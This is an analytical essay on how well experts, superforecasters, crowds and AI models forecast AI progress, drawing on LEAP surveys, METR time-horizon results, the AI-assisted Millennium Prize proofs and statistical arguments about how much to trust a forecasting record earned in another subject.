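The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland averaged by category to stop them from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. All three figures are below 100%, and the authors, who were grading themselves, had no obvious reason to make their scenario look too fast.

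Some of the people behind the scenario nevertheless did well in the AI Digest survey. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, though this covers only staff who agreed to share their names. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had overestimated progress. They gained on Cybench, where most participants had underestimated progress, and on public concern, which most had overestimated. People can therefore forecast a year of AI progress better than most and still consistently expect some measures to rise too fast.

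AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and stopped taking forecasts in January. Its questions cover the whole year, so it has no final results yet. But by spring, the progress the scenario implied for 2026 already looked far too fast on one measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be for a model to complete it 80% of the time, counting length as the hours a skilled person would need. At the scenario's pace, that figure would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May, the figure for the best model METR had measured was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so it would have to grow almost fortyfold in under eight months.

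### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same METR result made an expert panel's forecasts of AI progress look too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected monthly forecasts about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress.

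Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

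An earlier forecast proved too low even sooner. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

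That miss is real but smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. On a set that small, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Most LEAP questions concern 2027 or later, so the panel's record is still short, but changes in its forecasts offer indirect evidence of its calibration. A calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her own revisions, because if she expects to raise a probability next year, she should raise it now. When a group's forecasts keep moving the same way, its earlier ones were probably too cautious.

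LEAP has repeated one question so far, on how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Individually, 15% of people raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

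Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. They note that forecasts made with other methods have also moved earlier. But the wording of such questions can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the shift itself, and a shift doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

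Some of LEAP's questions can't test calibration in the ordinary way. One asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first presented as the chance of rapid progress. A critic objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the experts had been predicting their colleagues' opinions, and the institute changed the wording.

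Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than other groups do. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Several systems had matched superforecasters by July 2026, so 2028 looks like the best of the three forecasts so far. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them expected an early win because of how the test works. For example, it scores new systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat superforecasters by luck. They were partly forecasting the benchmark, which takes different knowledge from forecasting AI.

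### The Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

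AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours, and that another model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form a computer could check.

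The second came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that develop the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

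Even so, LEAP will almost certainly score the 2027 question as "no". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Neither proof can complete the wait before late 2028. The institute responded to the Riemann announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports the institute's position that computer checking isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

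The median expert's 10% for 2027 would therefore get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 under LEAP's rules. If the question had been whether AI would produce a proof by then, the same 10% would score 0.81. The better measure of the experts' judgment depends on what they thought they were forecasting. A solution had to be published by the end of 2025, less than five months after they answered, to count by the end of 2027. Few of them can have thought that had a 10% chance, so many had probably overlooked the rule and were forecasting whether AI would produce a proof by the end of 2027, in which case their forecasts were far too low.

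Mayland did read the rule and gave 2% for 2027. For 2030, where the wait matters less, he gave 40%, twice the median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, and he thinks some other forecasters may never have seen the statement.

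That worked, though it was a rival company that solved the problem, about two months after Hassabis's deadline. Relying on the most obvious authority would have worked less well. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems, and one of LEAP's experts cited this as a reason for a low forecast.

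A superforecaster could bring skills from geopolitics, such as reading the rules and weighing an interested party's claim. But Mayland is a single forecaster whom the institute chose to interview. The median superforecaster gave 20.5% for 2030, almost the same as the median expert's 20.4%, so general forecasting skill gave the superforecasters as a group no visible advantage.

The crowd on Metaculus was somewhat closer. In November 2025, it gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* A stricter question asked when an AI would solve a Millennium problem, and required it to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal (Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024). In June 2026, less than three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement,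 the median answer was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the announcement alone doesn't settle the question because the proof must also appear in a journal.

The two famous proofs in three months are closer to one failure for the sceptics than two, because both followed the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics. Both also followed years of human work. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. A forecaster could therefore have been right about what AI could do alone and still have been surprised by how little work remained.

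### Can models forecast progress in AI?

Models' extensive knowledge of AI research may not help them forecast it. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. They gave it to six models. The newest, GPT-5.4, had training data up to August 2025.

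The models were good at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time on events after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, all six models were right only 45% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Calibration showed the same split. On the multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the yes-or-no questions, every model was overconfident, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31. So a model can be well calibrated about how a scientific problem will be solved but badly calibrated about whether anyone will solve it, even when the questions come from the same set of advances.

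It's less clear that the yes-or-no questions measure forecasting. Four of the models could also be tested on events from before their training data ended, and they were right only 48% to 50% of the time. They should have done better on those events if the difficulty lay in predicting the future. The questions are also very specific. One true claim concerned the effects in mice of drugs that favour one step of a chemical exchange at an opioid receptor. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because so narrow a finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning is sensible in general, but the researchers had written many of the questions from existing papers, so narrow claims came true far more often than they would in ordinary forecasting.

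The models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. This resembles people's underestimates of AI, but part of the error arises because the researchers could include only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of many advances is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 36 months. Her middle estimate for each is month 18. If the test includes only the advances that arrived in the first 15 months, their average arrival is month 8, so her estimates look 10 months too late despite being perfectly calibrated.

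Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about events that hadn't happened yet. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6%, they asked the models to predict when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one question, but most human errors on AI benchmarks have also underestimated progress.

For AI alone, the researchers compared a model with people on 100 advances, giving both the same background material.

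| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 73% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Which method will work? | 67% correct | 40% correct |
| When will it happen? (1 is the exact month) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 with training data ending in October 2023, was already old when the study appeared. It got 53% of the full set of multiple-choice questions right, 26 percentage points behind GPT-5.4, so the comparison can't show that people still beat current models. The people may also have had an advantage because they answered after many of the advances had become public. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but someone can half-remember a result without realising it.

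Newer tests use newer models but provide little evidence of how well they forecast AI developments. In Metaculus's January to April 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, some of them about AI. The examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* include whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether the US government would class Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May. A bot could answer both well from business and political news without being good at forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

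## How much should a record in another subject count on an AI question?

Trusting a proven geopolitical forecaster about AI makes sense if her record reflects skill, the skill is general, the AI question requires it, and nobody better is available. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI, includes the argument that experts predict badly and superforecasters do much better, so everyone should move towards the superforecasters' views. Those who would rather defer to AI specialists reply that superforecasters earned their reputation on other questions.

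### Does the record show a general skill?

Superforecasters' scores are too consistent from year to year to be luck, but a forecaster can score consistently well by exploiting the scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that on some platforms, people can improve their expected score by entering much higher probabilities than they believe. Arb notes that the Good Judgment Project may have had this problem on questions that could close early.

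The flaw comes from averaging a forecaster's errors over the days a question stays open. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day of a ten-day question, and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only a tenth of the score. A forecaster who knows the chance is 20% therefore gets the best expected score by answering 71% on the first day. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project probably didn't exaggerate like this often, since they were only about 2 points overconfident on average.

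A good record can also come from a habit that happened to suit the period. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2% until the catastrophe happens, and there is an even chance that it won't happen for 34 years. When it does, the first forecaster loses as much to the second as she would have gained in 99 years without a catastrophe. Sempere suspects that forecasters have adapted to a period of slow technological change in a similar way.

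Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics. But nobody would ask a superforecaster instead of a grandmaster to predict the best move in a chess game, so whether the skill carries over must depend on the subject.

The advantage of specialists can differ even within world politics. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had a relevant postgraduate education and saw the topic as central to their work. The samples were small.

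The evidence on how well large groups forecast AI is mixed. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, describes an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, where forecasts were significantly better than chance but worse than the site's average across all subjects. Forecasters' skill may have only partly carried over to AI, or AI questions may be harder.

### Who has the right skills for AI questions?

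Some AI questions, such as whether a parliament will pass an AI law by June, are close to a superforecaster's usual work because they depend on votes, deadlines and how often such bills fail. Others, such as whether next year's models will be able to do something no current model can, depend much more on how the technology works. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating past results works well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it can't do yet. A forecaster who relies on extrapolation would therefore underestimate AI's future impact.

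Those who favour generalists answer that AI's effects also depend on regulation and on how fast businesses adopt it, and that no specialist has a proven record in all of these. That is a good reason to doubt specialists, but it isn't evidence that generalists do better.

Sarma and colleagues write that AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, that the reverse is true of superforecasters, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament does provide a little evidence, but it is mixed. Experts forecast better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks and worse on climate technology.

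The choice matters a great deal for the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

One explanation is that people who study a danger exaggerate it. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discusses this in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Experts in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters. But both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't alarmed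 about every danger. Data on past impacts make asteroids an easy case, though, and experts may still exaggerate dangers that lack such data.

Self-selection may have biased both groups in the tournament. Karger told 80,000 Hours that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks. The truth could also lie outside the range of both groups' estimates, so averaging them isn't necessarily safe.

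Proven forecasters disagree about AI, so choosing them doesn't settle the question either. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that expects more transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

Karger advises testing a decision with both groups' numbers. If a safety programme is worth its cost at a 0.38% risk of extinction, it is also worth it at 3%, so nobody needs to decide whom to trust. If it is worth its cost only at 3%, the disagreement matters and the decision-maker should be uncertain.

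### How far to discount an outside record

A forecaster who only just makes the top 2% in geopolitics is 2.05 standard deviations above the average. Let $r$ be the correlation between people's geopolitical records and their lasting accuracy on AI questions, and let $z$ be her position in geopolitics. If both follow normal distributions, the best guess for her position on AI, in standard deviations above the average, is

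$$rz.$$

None of the studies discussed here measures $r$, so the values of 0.3 and 0.6 below are only illustrations.

| | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess for her position on AI | 73rd percentile | 89th percentile |
| Chance that she is better than average on AI | 74% | 94% |
| Chance that she is in the top 2% on AI | 7% | 15% |

The Good Judgment Project's correlation of 0.65 between years implies that one year's record correlates at about 0.81 with lasting accuracy on the same mix of questions. Using 0.6 for a record in another subject therefore assumes that about three quarters of that correlation remains when the subject changes, and using 0.3 assumes that a little over a third remains.

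Even the lower value is a good reason to prefer her to a random member of the same crowd, but maybe not to an AI specialist. Suppose specialists are on average 0.8 standard deviations more accurate about AI than the crowd. If $r$ is 0.3, the superforecaster is 0.62 above the crowd and a specialist with no record would be a better choice, but if $r$ is 0.6, she is 1.23 above it and would be the better choice. Much of the argument about deference is about the sizes of $r$ and the specialists' advantage, which are both unknown.

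### Errors that everyone shares

A forecaster can be more accurate than nearly everyone else and still be badly wrong. Suppose the members of a crowd give AI events an average chance of 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between people, but 40% of the events happen. The more accurate forecasters in this crowd are the ones who give higher probabilities. Someone at the 73rd percentile says 13%. Someone at the 89th says 16%, which is 6 points closer to 40% than the average member but still 24 points too low.

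Resolved AI questions can reveal this problem, but a geopolitical record can't, because the crowd didn't make the mistake on geopolitical questions. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that the crowd is this far off about AI and an 80% chance that it is calibrated. Then three events happen, each of which the crowd gave a 10% chance. If the events are unrelated, all three happening is 64 times as likely if the crowd is wrong as if it is calibrated, and our 20% should rise to 94%. If one new model caused all three, they count as a single surprise that is only four times as likely, and our 20% should rise to 50%.

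### What a few AI results should change

Resolved AI questions also show how a forecaster compares with others, but only slowly. In the Good Judgment Project, a reliability of 0.88 over 121 questions implies that the luck in one question has about 16.5 times the variance of the lasting differences between people. Assume the same is true of AI questions. If a forecaster's average score on $n$ of them is $x$ standard deviations of lasting accuracy above the mean, the best guess for her position becomes

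$$\frac{\dfrac{rz}{1-r^2}+\dfrac{nx}{16.5}}{\dfrac{1}{1-r^2}+\dfrac{n}{16.5}}.$$

This is a weighted average of her results on AI and the guess based on her geopolitics record. The table shows this average for the same superforecaster when her AI results are disappointing ($x=-1$).

| Resolved AI questions | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73rd percentile | 89th percentile |
| 10 unrelated questions | 52nd | 73rd |
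| 30 unrelated questions | 35th | 51st |
| 30 questions whose luck correlates at 0.2 | 62nd | 82nd |

The 30 correlated questions carry only as much information as 4.4 unrelated ones, so they change the estimate less than ten unrelated questions do.

We can also ask how many AI questions a whole geopolitical record is worth. It gives as much information about someone's accuracy on AI as

$$16.5\times\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

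unrelated AI questions. That is fewer than two if $r$ is 0.3, and about nine if $r$ is 0.6. On these assumptions, years of success in geopolitics should count for less than a modest record on AI. But if the AI questions correlate at 0.2, even an unlimited number of them is worth only five unrelated ones. With $r$ at 0.6, the geopolitical record would then remain the better guide until the forecaster had answered AI questions that depended on different events.

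### From next year to 2100

A good record on short-range AI questions doesn't show that someone can forecast AI decades ahead. Sarma and colleagues contrast asking whether a model will score above 90% on an exam by next year with asking when AI will match human intelligence. A forecaster may be well calibrated on the first kind of question but badly on the second, because the second is vague and nobody gets feedback on it.

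Some habits that help people forecast months ahead may hurt their forecasts decades ahead. Sempere's example is assuming that things will change more slowly than one expects. People may not know where such a habit came from, so they may not know when to drop it.

The discount also compounds when the AI question is long-range. Suppose geopolitical records correlate at 0.6 with accuracy on short-range AI questions, and short-range accuracy correlates at 0.5 with long-range accuracy. If geopolitical skill helps with long-range AI questions only through short-range skill, geopolitical records correlate with long-range accuracy at 0.3, the product of the two. The superforecaster we placed at the 89th percentile for next year's AI questions would fall to the 73rd for questions about 2100.

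There is little evidence from other subjects. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy found it hard to learn much from old forecasting exercises because the forecasts were often too vague to check, rarely came with probabilities, and usually had no simple baseline for comparison.

The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied are an exception. Sempere reports that the experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 over 25 years, but the researchers had chosen events that rarely happen. If 8% of them happened, someone who always said 8% would also have scored about 0.07. More usefully, Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. If AI is similar, specialists who do better than others on next year's questions might keep some of that advantage in later years. But the study covered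 only two subjects, and both change much more slowly than AI.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a check on long-range forecasts that doesn't require waiting. If the risk of an event is 1% in each year, and the years are independent, the risk over a century is

$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%.$$

People can misjudge how risk accumulates. Someone who gives an AI disaster a 10% chance in the next five years, and thinks the risk will stay constant, should give it about 41% over 25 years. A forecaster who gives it only 12% over 25 years needs to explain why the risk will fall. The two forecasts can be consistent even if the original 10% is wrong.

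### Seed questions about AI

The obvious remedy is to test people on AI questions that resolve soon, as expert panels do with seed questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar, forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI. But it is hard to find short-range questions that help to settle the long-range disagreement.

Most questions so far haven't separated the more worried forecasters from the less worried ones. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the most and least worried participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave similar short-range forecasts, so the outcomes reveal little about which group to believe.

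Seed questions, which are used to test forecasters, are useful when the forecasters disagree on them. Suppose people who expect rapid AI progress give an event next year a 60% chance, while sceptics give it 10%, and we start out trusting both groups equally. If the event happens, the probability that the first group has the better view rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 31%. Tetlock and colleagues propose agreeing on such bets in advance. Each school of thought would stake its reputation and commit to how much it will change its mind.

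Such a test can provide much stronger evidence if it comes out one way than the other. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one.

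The institute's expert panel, LEAP, could supply better questions. It will run monthly until 2028, and one round was designed to test whether AI will speed up AI research enough to cause an explosion in capabilities. That idea is central to the case for rapid change, so people's accuracy on those questions should be more relevant than their accuracy on an ordinary benchmark.

Vague concepts are another obstacle. For example, one of Sempere's colleagues knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers. This captures the concept better, but the outcomes of overlapping questions tend to be correlated, which makes them less useful for ranking forecasters. A set of seed questions therefore needs to cover capabilities, revenue and regulation, over several generations of models.

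Questions about human extinction can't serve as seed questions for scoring forecasters, because nobody would be alive to check the forecasts if it happened. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. They would also use such methods to judge which short-range questions are most informative. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about questions without known answers, but like scoring people by their agreement with the crowd, it rewards any error that the forecasters share.

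### What to ask of a model

A buyer who wants to use a model's forecasts about AI can ask for a test of its calibration on AI questions, with the same model version and answer format the buyer will use. A good result on yes-or-no questions about elections is a poor substitute if the buyer wants 90% ranges for the cost of computing power.

A model's version includes everything around it, such as its search tools, instructions and any recalibration. In a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, the five best bots beat simpler bots by 5 to 11 points per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the site's analyses. That advantage is about equal to the gain from nine months of progress in the models themselves. Small changes can also make forecasts worse. Metaculus tuned the instructions for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's users, but on live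 questions the model averaged 2.8 points with the new instructions and 4.7 with the original ones.

Test results also go out of date. On one benchmark described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. If a model's accuracy falls but its confidence doesn't, it will become overconfident, so a buyer should ask when the test took place and repeat it regularly.

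The questions in a forecasting record should resemble the ones the buyer needs answered. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, a question that has little in common with the problems its clients bring. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but a policymaker worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks could reasonably make the same complaint.

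The buyer should ask for confidence and accuracy separately, on events that hadn't happened when the model answered. It takes about 64 unrelated questions to distinguish a 10-point error in forecasts of 80% from luck, and more if the answers depend on the same few model releases.
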